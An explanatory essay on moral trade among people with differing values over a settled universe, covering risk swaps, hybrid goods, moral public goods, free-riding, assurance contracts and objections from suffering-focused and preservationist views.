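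People's time preferences vary enough for such trades. Trammell cites a survey of donors in the effective altruism community, in which 377 people answered a question about time preference. Of these, 44% reported none, and 10% reported a rate of 5% a year or more. This community is unusually concerned with the far future, so other people may be more impatient.

Trammell also notes the classic economic result that, in some models, the most patient people end up with all of society's wealth because they consume less and invest more.

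### Risk

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that even a very advanced society might be unable to find out in advance which distant galaxies aliens have already settled. People who dislike risk would then value a claim on a distant galaxy less than risk-neutral people, who care only about the average result.

Suppose two parties each own 10 units of resources near Earth and a claim to 90 units far away. There is a 50% chance that aliens hold the whole distant region, which would make both claims worthless, so each party expects 55 units on average. One party is risk-neutral. The other is cautious and judges her prospects by the average of the square root of what she gets, which makes them worth about as much to her as a certain 43 units. If she trades 27 units of her distant claim for the other party's 10 nearby units, her prospects become worth about as much to her as a certain 46 units,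 and the risk-neutral party's average rises from 55 to 58.5.

The cautious party's average holdings fall to 51.5, so the trade moves resources towards the linear view. Forethought predicts a much larger shift, in which people with sublinear preferences trade away most of their resources through swaps like this one, giving up riskier distant claims for guaranteed resources near Earth.

Whether they would give up that much depends on how quickly their returns diminish. The cautious party in the example loses only about 6% of her average holdings. But if she wanted 20 guaranteed units and had no use for more, she would hand over her entire claim for the other party's 10 nearby units. Her average would fall from 55 to 20, while the linear party's would rise to 90.

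The discount that cautious people would accept also depends on whether their claims share the same risk. If each distant galaxy had a separate 50% chance of being empty, someone with claims to thousands of them could count on getting about half. She would face hardly any overall risk and would have no reason to sell at a large discount. Cautious people would accept a large discount only if most claims depended on the same fact, such as whether intelligent life is common. But then the risk-neutral party could lose everything at once. If aliens hold the distant region in the example, the cautious party ends up with 20 units and the risk-neutral party with none.

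Repeated gambles make this difference more extreme. A commenter on the forum post *All About Concave and Convex Agents* points out that people who value each added unit of resources more than the last would keep gambling until almost all of them had nothing. People with linear preferences can face the same problem. Suppose someone who cares only about the average result is repeatedly offered a bet with a 60% chance of doubling her stake and a 40% chance of losing it. She stakes everything each time, because the average grows by 20% with every bet. After ten bets she has a 0.6% chance of owning 1,024 times her original fortune, and otherwise has nothing.

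If 1,000 people did this with independent bets, about six would still have money, and together those six would own roughly six times what the whole group started with. If all 1,000 bet on the same events, the group would have a 99.4% chance of losing everything. Resources would therefore move reliably towards linear views only if people with those views took many independent risks.

Commenters on the post also disagree about whether such a person should bet this way. Some think she should follow the Kelly criterion, a rule for staking only part of one's wealth so that it grows as fast as possible in the long run. Under this rule, she would stake a fifth of her wealth on this bet. If people with linear preferences followed the rule, they would buy fewer risky claims, and resources would shift towards them more slowly but more safely.

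### When nobody knows how large the universe is

The same post describes two friends, Amicus and Vespasian, who make a deal before they know how rich they will be. They are equally likely to have 10 gold coins each or 40 each. Each extra coin matters less than the last to Amicus and more than the last to Vespasian. Vespasian promises to give Amicus some coins if they are poor, and Amicus promises to return the same number if they are rich. Both gain from this deal. If the gift is 10 coins, Amicus ends up with 20 or 30 instead of 10 or 40, and Vespasian ends up with nothing or 50. A Vespasian who valued every coin equally would also agree if he got back slightly more than he gave, such as 10 coins for 9.

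Wei Dai's forum post *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (2014) applies this kind of bargain to the size of the universe. Tom is a total utilitarian who hardly discounts the future, and Eve is an egoist who discounts it heavily. They think the universe is equally likely to support only about 10¹²⁰ computing operations or a number far too large to write out. Tom agrees to give Eve his entire $1 million if the universe is small, and Eve agrees to give Tom $100,000 if it is large.

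Eve gains $450,000 on average. Tom gains if a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the large universe as in the small one, and he thinks it does vastly more than that. More generally, a bounded view would get more control if the universe turned out to be small, and an unbounded view would get more if it turned out to be large. Suppose each view would otherwise control half of the resources, the large universe is a million times bigger, and the bounded view cares equally about its share in either case. If the bounded view gets full control of the small universe and a quarter of the large one, its value rises from 0.5 to 0.625. The unbounded view's expected value rises by about 50%.

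Current cosmology suggests that the universe is of the small kind, so if Tom and Eve had signed the contract, Tom would now owe her $1 million. Dai asks whether Tom should act as if they had signed it, and asks the same about a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had suggested that such a person imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is, and the delegates bargain over what the person should do. The delegates who care about astronomical waste, the value lost when a civilisation leaves its reachable resources unused, would have traded away their votes in small universes. The remaining delegates would tell the person not to worry about most of the galaxies. Dai still cared about those galaxies, and so doubted that both the deal and the parliament model were sound.

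According to one family of theories, people should honour the unsigned deal because they should follow the policy that would have looked best before they learned their situation. Averaged over both possible universes, keeping such bargains is better by both Tom's and Eve's values. Amicus would keep his promise for similar reasons, even though he gains nothing by paying once he is rich.

However, the policy is good for Tom only if Eve would have reciprocated in the large universe. A contract would have settled this, but without one he has to guess, and an egoist who heavily discounts the future seems unlikely to honor a bargain she never made. A commenter on the story of the two friends' pact similarly argues that once a coin toss has settled an agreement, the loser has little reason to honor it unless the other side can reliably predict what she will do. The problem is smaller inside one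 person's imagined parliament, because the same person carries out the decision in either universe.

The terms of an unsigned deal are also unclear. Eve might have promised $50,000 or $200,000 instead, and Tom would have agreed to either. The price also depends on when they supposedly made the bargain, because someone in 1900 would have given different odds of a large universe from someone in 2000. Anyone who wants to enforce the deal has to choose these details, and could choose them to suit the side she prefers.

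So a deal that nobody made gives the bounded side no claim against actual utilitarians. It can give Tom a reason to yield only if he already accepts that kind of decision theory and believes that Eve would have done the same in his place. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai later accepted that a total utilitarian might reject the argument, and suggested looking instead for sources of value that might be much greater than anything this universe can hold.

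People could still make such a deal in practice, because physicists may be wrong about how much is reachable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the accessible resources are a million times larger than they seem, and that without a deal each side would control half either way. A linear side would give up its entire half of a universe of the expected size in exchange for an extra 0.01% of the larger one, because it expects to gain about twice as much as it loses. The bounded side's expected value would rise from 0.5 to 0.995.

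But the linear side would have a 99% chance of ending up with nothing, a kind of gamble that critics call fanatical. The deal also moves resources in the opposite direction from the trades over alien settlement, since the linear side would probably lose its share of the universe. A common-sense group that already had the Milky Way would gain nothing from it.

### What better advice would change

Some trades happen only because the parties disagree about probabilities. Suppose one party thinks a claim to 100 distant units has a 20% chance of delivering them, and another thinks the chance is 60%. If both are risk-neutral, the first should be willing to sell the claim for 40 nearby units, and each expects to gain 20. But whatever the true chance is, one party's average gain equals the other's average loss.

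Moorhouse and MacAskill expect such trades to become less common if superintelligent advisers lead investors to agree about the future. People would lose little overall, since the trades only move resources from the person who was more wrong to the person who was less wrong. But they suggest that disagreements could last, because people may choose AI advisers that were trained in different ways and might not agree on questions with little evidence.

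Advice would not remove the gains from trade between people who value different things. Someone who loves the Milky Way would still want it after learning everything about the other galaxies. An impatient person could understand the distant future perfectly and still care little about it, though she might change her mind after more reflection.

People could trade over risk only while the outcome was uncertain. If a telescope showed which galaxies aliens had settled, a cautious owner of an occupied galaxy would have nothing left to sell, and there would be no uncertainty left to insure against. The same applies to bargains about the size of the universe. People who want to insure each other against either risk have to agree before their advisers work out the answer.

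## Two linear views: goods that serve both sides

Once a common-sense group has the Milky Way, people with linear views still have to divide the billions of other galaxies among themselves. Some may be total utilitarians who disagree about what makes a life go well, and others may want copies of themselves. If none of them prefers one place to another, discounts the future or minds risk, they have no reason to swap galaxies, and dividing the galaxies peacefully saves only what a fight would have destroyed.

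People with different linear views can gain more by changing what they build. Two parties can build something that both value highly. Many people can also pool their resources for something that all of them value a little, instead of each funding what they like best.

### Hybrid goods

A hybrid good is a single use of resources that scores high on two or more views. Suppose two parties each own half of all resources, and each sees no value in the other's favourite use of them. If they act separately, each gets half of its maximum possible value. Suppose also that a hybrid good gives each party a fraction *h* of the value that its own favourite would give with the same resources. If they put everything into the hybrid good, each gets *h* times its maximum possible value. Both gain only if *h* is more than 1/2, and each can at most double its value, since *h* can't exceed 1.

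With *n* equal parties, each can get 1/*n* of its maximum alone. A hybrid good that gives each party a fraction *h* of its maximum benefits them all if *h* is more than 1/*n*, and it can multiply what each gets by at most *n*. For example, ten parties would each get 10% of their maximum alone, so they would all prefer a hybrid good that gave each of them 20%.

Two views are resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, so *h* is close to 1. This is possible even if each party thinks the other's ideal is nearly worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of hedonists, who care only about bliss, and people who care mainly about wisdom, which they think is good for us whether or not we enjoy it. Neither group would want the other's ideal society, but they might agree to create one whose members are both very blissful and very wise.

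The gain from building minds that are both blissful and wise depends on how much of the resources for a blissful mind would also go into a wise one. Suppose that the best kind of blissful mind uses 1 unit of resources, with 0.6 for the parts that any mind needs and 0.4 for the parts that produce bliss. A wise mind also uses 1 unit, with 0.4 for the parts that produce wisdom. A mind that is both then uses 1.4 units, so a galaxy can support 71% as many of them. Each side gets 0.71 of its maximum instead of the 0.5 it would get from an equal split, a gain of 43%. If the two kinds of mind had no parts in common, a mind that is both would use 2 units, and the two sides would do just as well building separately.

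With more parties, the gain in this example falls far short of the *n*-fold limit. If 100 parties each wanted a different quality, and each quality cost 0.4 units, a mind with all of them would cost 40.6 units. Each party would get about 2.5 times what it could get alone. A gain close to a hundredfold would require a single design that was nearly perfect by all 100 parties' standards, and Forethought doubts, in its article on moral public goods, that such a design usually exists.

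Bliss might also get in the way of wisdom, and saving on parts would not fix that. Imagine a range of possible minds with the hedonist's ideal at one end and the wisdom-lover's at the other, and let *d* be a mind's distance from a party's ideal, as a fraction of the range. If value falls in proportion to *d*, the midpoint gives each party exactly half, so neither gains over dividing the galaxies equally. If it falls slowly at first, as 1 − *d*², the midpoint gives each party 0.75. If it falls steeply, as e^(−10*d*), the midpoint gives each less than 1%, and both would much rather have their own galaxies.

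Moorhouse and MacAskill expect something like the steep case for linear views that don't discount the future. They think each view's most efficient way of producing value is probably very specific, so a compromise would lose most of the value on both views.

The parties can also build different things. In another example from Forethought, two people own a galaxy each. One would create a society of maximal bliss, and the other would create one whose members are perfectly free. Suppose the first can give her society 40% of the greatest possible freedom while keeping 95% of the bliss, and the second can provide 40% of the greatest possible bliss while keeping 95% of the freedom. If both agree to do this, each gets 1.35 galaxies' worth of value instead of 1. Even if each galaxy could reach 99.999% on both measures, each person would get slightly less than 2.

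The limit of 2 also assumes that neither party would value the other's galaxy without a trade. If the blissful society would have had 30% of the greatest possible freedom anyway, and the free society 30% of the greatest possible bliss, each party would start with 1.3 galaxies' worth of value. Trade could then increase that value by at most 54%.

A hybrid good can more than triple the value that a party with a small share gets. Suppose one party owns 90% of all resources, the other owns 10%, and spending everything on a hybrid good would give each of them 0.8 of its maximum value. If they spend 40% of all resources on the hybrid good and the rest on the larger party's favourite good, the larger party's value rises from 0.9 to 0.92 and the smaller party's from 0.1 to 0.32. The larger party wouldn't agree to spend everything on the hybrid good, because its value would fall to 0.8. In general,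 a hybrid good can help two linear parties if the fractions it gives them add up to more than 1.

### Why similar views may gain less

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people with similar values can be among the worst partners for this kind of trade. In their example, Annie and Bob both think that worship matters most, but they worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob agree with each other much more than either does with Claudia, but no hybrid good can serve them both because nobody can worship two rival gods in the same act. If they divided each worshipper's time equally, each would get half of the most they could get, the same as if they divided the planets equally.

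Annie could do much better with Claudia. Suppose Claudia values living ecosystems wherever they are, and worshippers could live in small monasteries in a planet's forests. If a shared planet gave Annie 90% of the worship that a fully built-up planet would, and Claudia 80% of the wild nature that an uninhabited one would, both would gain greatly by sharing all their planets.

Some similar views have little to gain from trade because each side already gets most of what it wants. Imagine two hedonists who favour slightly different experiences, each thinking the other's favourite is 90% as good as her own. If each owns half of everything and uses it for her own favourite, each already gets 95% of the most she could get, so no agreement could improve her result by more than about 5%.

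Two people who accept the same moral theory may still be more like Annie and Bob than like these hedonists. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that two classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best, and about which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. If each thought the other's choice nearly worthless, they would compete for the same resources. The best trading partners value different features of the same thing, as long as neither feature interferes with the other.

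### Goods that everyone values a little

Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it, as with street lights. A moral public good is something that many people value for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that the sight of poverty distressed him, and that he benefited equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid. He thought people might be willing to give only if everyone else did.

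The name comes from *Moral public goods*, in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano (writing as paulfchristiano) imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles, each of whom earns as much as 10,000 peasants. Everyone's welfare rises with the logarithm of their income, and each noble cares as much about herself as about all the peasants put together. A coin does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about herself. By her own values, then, giving away a coin achieves 1% as much as keeping it. If a law made every noble give a coin, the peasants would get 1,000 coins while each noble gave up one, and she would value that ten times as much as keeping her coin.

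A commenter on the post calculated that the nobles would prefer any tax below 90% to no tax, and that they would like a rate of about 45% best. Christiano thinks the argument supports taxes of around 50%, not 99%.

Another commenter objected that Christiano had chosen nobles who were just charitable enough to support a tax but not quite charitable enough to give on their own, and that such people may be rare in practice. But the range between the two is wide. A noble would give alone if she cared about each peasant at least one ten-thousandth as much as about herself, and she would support a small tax if she cared at least one ten-millionth as much. These thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, the number of nobles, and the gap grows with the number of people who would contribute.

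In Forethought's article, Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor apply the idea to a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill his galaxy with simulated copies of himself, which nobody else values, or with something that everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Both kinds of value are linear, and each owner values his own copies 1,000 times as much as the same quantity of the shared good.

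If the owners act separately, each fills his galaxy with copies, which he values at 1. He values a galaxy of the shared good at only 0.001, but if all the owners choose it, there will be a million galaxies of it. Each owner values that total at 1,000, which is 1,000 times as much as he values his galaxy of copies.

The shared good is a hybrid good with a very low *h*, giving each party only 0.001 of its maximum. With a million parties, though, the threshold for *h* is one in a million, and the gain is *n* × *h*, or 1,000. At the same *h*, a thousand parties would break even and two could not gain.

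Someone who owned more than a thousandth of all resources would refuse the deal, because she would get more from filling her share with copies than from seeing the entire universe filled with the shared good. The others could go ahead without her, but they would get less of the shared good. This is the main reason Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor want power to be spread widely. They guess that people might value their private wants a few thousand or a few million times as much as the shared good, and that a few billion times is somewhat plausible. The deal would then need thousands, millions or billions of people with comparable shares.

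### One dictator or 10 billion owners

The same article includes a fuller model with a total of $100 trillion. Each person's satisfaction follows the earlier formula for comforts (*x*) and copies (*y*), with a term added for the total that everybody spends on the shared good (*g*):

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

Each of these goods costs $1 a unit. Nobody values other people's comforts or copies. The table shows spending under one dictator, 10 billion equal owners acting separately, and 10 billion acting together. The last column applies the formula to the results.

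| Who decides | Comforts | Copies | Shared good | Satisfaction of each owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 | 2.5 trillion |
| 10 billion owners, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| 10 billion owners, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

The dictator and the separate owners, who have $10,000 each, spend their first $400 on comforts and the rest on copies, as in the earlier example. Spending another dollar on the shared good would add only 5 × 10⁻¹² to anyone's satisfaction.

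If all 10 billion people act together and each gives one more dollar, the shared good receives another $10 billion. That is worth 0.05 to each person, twice as much as she would get from spending her dollar on copies. Everyone therefore stops buying copies and cuts spending on comforts from $400 to $100, because beyond $100 another dollar on comforts adds less than 0.05.

The owners' satisfaction doesn't quite double, although they have completely changed what they buy. Each of them values copies 5 billion times as much as the shared good, so 10 billion people are only twice as many as they need for joint spending on the shared good to match spending on copies. If 4 billion people had these preferences, a dollar from each would add only 0.02 to a person's satisfaction, and they would go back to buying copies.

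### Free-riding

Each owner would do better still if the others contributed to the shared good and she didn't. In the example with a million galaxies, an owner who withdraws loses one galaxy of the shared good, worth 0.001 to her, and gains a galaxy of copies, worth 1. Her total rises from 1,000 to almost 1,001. The gain is small compared with what she already has, but she gets it whatever the others do. If all the owners withdraw, each ends up with 1.

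Governments solve this problem today by taxing everyone. Christiano argues in *Moral public goods* that force is essential to how a state feeds the hungry, and that libertarians are wrong to say donations could do it just as well. He accepts that purely selfish people would lose a little. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor add that even in a democracy, members of a minority may have to pay for goods they don't care about while the goods they do value go unfunded. The three would prefer a system in which any group could pay for what its members value.

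The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that people sometimes provide public goods without being forced to. Lighthouses may once have relied on harbour fees, which worked because ships that never entered the harbour got less from the light. Such fees wouldn't work for a happy civilisation, because nobody can stop people who didn't contribute from valuing it.

Social norms are another option. Christiano (2020), in *Distributed public goods provision*, proposes that each person should give 100 times what a 1% increase in the good's funding would be worth to her. Suppose the million galaxy owners have each given $1 to the shared good. Another 1% would be $10,000, which is worth as much to each of them as $10 of copies, so under the norm each should give $1,000. The amount each should give keeps rising as the total grows, until they have spent everything on the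 shared good, which is what they would all choose together. Christiano argues that newcomers who ignored the norm could not make the original group worse off. But people would have to follow the norm voluntarily, and Davidson and his co-authors doubt that social pressure works well in groups larger than a few thousand.

They had more hope for voluntary contracts at first. Under an assurance contract, people agree to pay only if enough others agree too. If the contract requires everyone's signature, nobody can free-ride, since one refusal cancels it. But it then fails if even one person is irrational, or if its designer misjudged one person's values. If it requires only 90% of people to sign, each person may hope to be among the 10% who benefit without paying.

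Their model shows how often this hope can make a contract fail. Suppose 1,000 people each value the shared good 1% as much as their own copies, and each can sign a contract to pay $1. If at least 900 sign, the contract takes effect and everyone gets a benefit worth $9. People are indifferent between signing and not signing when each signs with a probability of about 89.5%. The contract then succeeds only about a third of the time.

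| People | Value of shared good relative to copies | Benefit to each if the contract succeeds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | $9 | 33% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | $90,000 | 99% |
| 100 million | 0.001% | $900 | About 0.1% |

In the last row, each person could get $900 for $1, and the contract would still almost always fail. With 100 million people, the chance that one signature makes the difference is tiny, so a person needs an enormous benefit to make signing worthwhile. (The article gives the chance of success in this case as 0.001%, but its equation yields about 0.1%.)

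Other kinds of contract that Davidson and his co-authors considered have similar faults. A dominant assurance contract pays the signers a little if it fails. This makes signing slightly more attractive, but the main reason to refuse is still the hope that the contract will succeed anyway. Quadratic funding needs somebody to subsidize private donations. They also cite a proof by Saijo and Yamato (2010) that no voluntary scheme can guarantee that everyone will contribute to a good of this kind. The proof covers only some single-round schemes, so a scheme with several rounds, in which people could see who had already paid, might do better.

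Superintelligent advisers could help people trust each other's promises, but a free-rider would rather not promise anything. An adviser that could predict exactly who would accept a deal might make a unanimous contract less fragile by offering it only to those people. But MacAskill explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that a person who expected such an offer could alter her own mind so that she no longer cared about the shared good. She would then have no reason to sign, and the others would pay for the thing she used to value. Everybody else would have the same incentive, so in the end there may be nobody who cares about the shared good.

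The designers of the contract could promise in advance to include everyone who had ever cared about the good. If one of those people then stopped caring about it, the whole deal would fail, which would be bad by her original values. But this works only if the designers promise before people change their values, so designers and potential contributors would race to commit first. A tax avoids the race because people owe it regardless of their values. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor therefore favour keeping one government, or a small number of them, with the power to tax, provided that many people share control over what the taxes fund.

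### Cooperation without contact

Evidential cooperation in large worlds could lead people to fund shared goods without any tax or contract. It extends the idea that someone in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, should cooperate with an opponent who thinks much as she does. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) applies this idea to distant civilisations. Suppose that, far beyond our reach, a vast number of people decide how to spend their resources in much the same way as one galaxy owner. If she pays for the shared good, she has evidence that many of them do too, and she values the good wherever it is. If she buys copies of herself, she has evidence that they buy copies of themselves, which are worthless to her. She can't free-ride, because if she keeps her money she should expect them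 to keep theirs. A dictator who owned every reachable galaxy would have the same reason to pay. The argument requires a universe large and varied enough to contain these people, and some correlation between their decisions and hers, though Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think even a 1% correlation could be enough. The others must also value the same shared good but have different private wants, and the three disagree about how often people who reason alike would differ in their private wants. She must consider not only what her choice causes but also what it is evidence of. Causal decision theorists consider only what their choices cause, and as *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) explains, they will not cooperate with people they can't affect. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the argument makes him more optimistic, but that he wouldn't rely on a forecast of which decision theory and cosmology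 future people will accept.

### Other kinds of preference

All these gains from shared goods assume that people value both their private wants and the shared good linearly, or nearly so. The table below shows the share of all resources that goes to the shared good in this case and three others. The first row comes from the $100 trillion model, and the others use small numbers of people to illustrate cases that Forethought's article discusses in general terms.

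| Preferences | One owner | Many owners, separately | Many owners, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in copies and in the shared good | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Diminishing returns in both (√*x* + 0.1√*g*, 100 people) | 1% | 0.01% | 50% |
| A fixed 10% for the shared good | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Private wants that stop at 1 unit (10 people with 100 units, shared good valued at 0.05) | 99% | 90% | 90% |

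In the second row, dividing resources among more people makes things worse unless they cooperate. A single owner soon satisfies most of her private wants and starts to spend on the shared good. If a hundred people each have a hundredth as much, they still have more urgent uses for their money, and each ignores how her spending benefits the other 99. If they act together, the benefit to all 100 outweighs their private wants. Spreading power without getting people to cooperate might therefore reduce spending on the shared good.

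People who spend a fixed share of their budget on good causes don't respond to cooperation, although it would get them more for the same money. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor note that such a person doesn't really treat the shared good as a public good, because she values her own contribution and not the total. Warm feelings about giving work the same way, since only the giver gets them. A commenter on Christiano's post suspected that much charity is like this. He argued that if people really cared about ending extreme poverty, their countries would have tried harder to coordinate on foreign aid. He later said he had overlooked the World Bank and the target for rich countries to give 0.7% of their income. The more altruism is of this kind, the less people can gain from acting together.

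In the last row, a dictator funds more of the shared good than 10 equal owners do. She spends 1 unit on her private wants, has no use for more, and gives the other 99 to the shared good. The 10 owners each spend 1 unit privately and together give 90. Cooperating doesn't raise this total, because each owner values a unit of the shared good at only 0.05. If all 10 gave up their private unit, each would gain 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, half of what she lost. If each valued a unit of the shared good at 0.2, they would give all 100 units when cooperating, 1 more than the dictator.

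The dictator can put more toward the shared good because she satisfies only one person's private wants and gives the other nine people nothing. This advantage would be very small if private wants were modest by cosmic standards. If 10 billion people each wanted a whole star, they would use about one in a trillion of the accessible stars, so a dictator could add almost nothing to the shared good by ignoring them.

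### Which good the money goes to

People who value many things may not cooperate with the largest possible group. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor give the example of a nationalist who values a unit of resources at 1 if it goes to copies of himself, at 0.01 if it benefits his nation, and at 0.0001 if it goes to a good that everyone in the world values. There are 10 billion people, and a billion of them are nationalists for the same country. If he cooperates with the other nationalists and each gives one unit to the nation, the total is worth 10 million to him. If he cooperates with everyone and each gives one unit to the global good, the total is worth only 1 million to him.

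He would therefore rather join the smaller group. It contains a tenth of the people, so he prefers the national good if he values it more than ten times as much as the global one. If the whole population were divided into ten such nations and everyone felt the same way, they would fill the universe with ten national projects, and nobody would fund the global good. Each person would still do far better than by buying copies of himself.

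Cooperation can thus make people's spending less selfish without making it impartial. Humans may especially value minds like their own, so they might fund societies of happy humans even if other kinds of mind could get more joy from the same resources. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill raises a different worry about cooperation between distant civilisations. Almost any civilisation needs knowledge, survival and a growing population, so its members may come to value these things for their own sake. If these are what all civilisations have in common, everybody might fund them, even though MacAskill thinks they are probably valuable only as a means to something else.

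The trade also needs some agreement and some disagreement. If everyone came to share exactly the same values, they would fund the same good without a deal. If they had nothing in common, they could gain only from whatever hybrid goods they could find. A group that shares a goal could still cooperate even if the rest of the world had other goals, but a smaller group would gain less. If only 1% of the million galaxy owners valued the shared good, those 10,000 people could gain tenfold by funding it together, compared with a thousandfold if all million valued it.

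## Objections to how others use their share, and threats

The Milky Way bargain works only if the common-sense group doesn't mind what the utilitarians do in the other galaxies. Most people would probably mind if one of those galaxies were full of torture, even if nobody near Earth ever saw it.

We can add such objections to the model of a divided pool, in which the linear side holds a share *x*, and the satiable side holds a share *y* and needs only *k*. Suppose the linear side's favourite use of resources involves something the satiable side thinks bad. Let *d* be how bad this would be if it filled the whole universe, on a scale where the satiable side's own utopia is worth 1. The satiable side's value is then

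min(*y*/*k*, 1) − *dx*.

The first term stops rising once the satiable side has *k*, but the second keeps getting worse as the linear side settles more galaxies. If *d* is 100 and the linear side holds 99% of everything, the satiable side has its complete utopia but a total value of −98.

The linear side could give up the practice. Let *c* be the fraction of its value that it would lose by doing so. As a share of everything the linear side could hope for, satisfying the other side completely then costs

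*k* + *c*(1 − *k*).

When *k* is one billionth, this is almost exactly *c*. If an objection makes the linear side lose 0.1%, the loss is a million times as large as giving up the Milky Way, though still easy to bear. A 70% loss would leave little to bargain over.

An objection can also make trade possible, because the linear side can offer to give up the practice in exchange for the satiable side's spare galaxies. Without an objection, the linear side could offer only more galaxies, which would give a satiable side with secure holdings no reason to trade. If the satiable side owns a share *s* and hands over nearly all of it, the linear side ends up with 1 − *c* instead of the 1 − *s* it would have without a deal, so it gains whenever *c* is smaller than *s*.

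Someone who owned 5% of the universe could therefore pay for a ban that cost 2%, but not one that cost 20%. At 20%, she could still buy a ban covering a quarter of the universe, which would limit the practice to 75% of it instead of 95%. If *c* were 100%, paying would get her no more than keeping her own galaxies empty.

### Suffering

People with suffering-focused views think that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which advocates such views, says in its *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* that academic philosophers support some asymmetry of this kind more often than a strict symmetry. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* describes a wider group who mainly want to reduce whatever is bad, including inequality or frustrated preferences. *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) has a chapter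 arguing that it is wrong to create happiness when this results in suffering, and another urging readers to be cooperative.

On the strictest version, an empty galaxy is as good as a galaxy can be. Someone who believes this needs no resources, so *k* is zero, and she bargains only over what other people do.

Meeting her objection may take few resources if her neighbours also dislike suffering. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* gives a general reason to expect that they will. It argues that future people may value what we value, or things we are indifferent to, but are very unlikely to value exactly what we disvalue. Most objections would then concern side effects that nobody wants for their own sake. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of digital minds in their Forethought essay. Even if most people cared little about how such minds felt, a minority who did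 care could bargain for large improvements, as long as these took few resources.

Suppose that, without safeguards, 1% of a utilitarian civilisation's resources would go to minds that suffer because of accidents or carelessness, and that each 0.1% of resources used for safeguards cuts this suffering tenfold. A utilitarian who gives suffering and happiness equal weight would stop at about 0.17%, because he would value further resources more for creating happiness. Suffering minds would still use about 0.02% of resources, or about 2 quintillion stars' worth in a universe of 10²² stars. Using 2% for safeguards would reduce this to one star's worth. A suffering-focused person who owned 5% of the universe could give the utilitarian her galaxies in return for these safeguards. He would then end up with 98% of his maximum instead of a little under 95%.

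The example optimistically assumes that each further step works as well as the last. If one mind in a trillion suffered however much anyone spent on preventing it, there would be 10 billion stars' worth of suffering, or about half a star's worth for each galaxy settled. Someone who cared about the total would then want fewer galaxies settled, ideally none. Some people also think that no amount of good can outweigh extreme suffering, and *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* faults MacAskill's book for skipping the question of whether it can. People with this view would regard even the one star's worth remaining in the example as making the whole future bad, but they should still prefer the deal, because the alternative is far more suffering.

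### An untouched cosmos

A deal is harder to reach with someone who thinks that lifeless places should stay untouched. The utilitarian cannot settle a galaxy and also leave it alone, so he loses all the value of each galaxy he spares, and *c* is 100%. The two can gain from a deal only if she cares less about the last untouched galaxies than about the first. The table shows what she would accept instead of a contest in which each has a 50% chance of deciding for the whole universe.

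| What she values | Least untouched share she would accept | Most the settlers could keep |
|---|---|---|
| A reserve of 0.1% of the universe, and nothing beyond it | 0.05% | 99.95% |
| The square root of the untouched share | 25% | 75% |
| Each untouched galaxy equally | 50% | 50% |
| Only a universe with no settlement anywhere | 100% | 0% |

The settlers would give up any share below half, so the first two versions leave plenty of room for agreement. In the third, both sides value resources linearly and can gain only what a fight would destroy. In the last, no division is acceptable to her. The best they could do is draw lots, which would spare them the fighting but leave each with the same even chance of winning.

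How much settlers would have to give up to satisfy her therefore depends heavily on why she wants the cosmos untouched. If she minded only changes that someone near Earth could eventually learn about, then going by Ord's figures, settlers could probably satisfy her by avoiding the nearest 2 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. They would give up about a tenth of everything, compared with a billionth for the Milky Way.

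A preservationist might also have trouble protecting the galaxies she won. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* suggests that people who object to "space pollution" would probably settle less of space than people who want to spread. It adds that many groups may settle space first to keep up with rivals and pursue their real aims later. She might likewise have to send probes everywhere to keep other settlers out, and then decide whether a galaxy containing probes still counted as untouched.

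### Rights

A universal right not to be tortured would require most people with linear views to give up something they hardly value, but other rights would require much larger sacrifices. A hedonist's most efficient design might be a mind that feels intense bliss for a few seconds and is then deleted to make room for the next. Someone who thinks it wrong to end a life without consent would object to almost everything in that hedonist's galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that people might design digital beings to serve willingly, and even to enjoy it, which could still be wrong. If the linear side's whole economy ran on such servants, a ban would also require a large sacrifice.

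How much a ban harms the linear side depends on how good the best permitted alternative is. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the very best uses of resources probably produce far more value than almost any others. If the best permitted use were 30% as good as the banned one, the linear side would lose 70% of the value it could otherwise get. They cite a survey in which people compared their most intense experience with their second most intense, and over half said the first was at least twice as intense. People's memories of their own lives are weak evidence about engineered minds, but if the best designs differ by a similar factor, banning a single design could be as bad for the linear side as losing half the universe.

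Some people treat rights as limits on their own conduct. Someone who thinks she must not torture, and has no view about how much torture the world contains, makes no demands on distant settlers, so *d* is zero. But she might still refuse to sell galaxies to people who would do terrible things there, because the sale would make her an accomplice. Similarly, Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a person could think carbon offsets make the world better and still think it wrong to buy them.

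### How threats differ from trade

A suffering-focused person might pay a utilitarian to adopt better safeguards. The payment makes both better off if he had really planned to do without them. But if he drew up a careless plan in order to be paid to drop it, he is extorting her, even though the payment and the safeguards could be the same in both cases.

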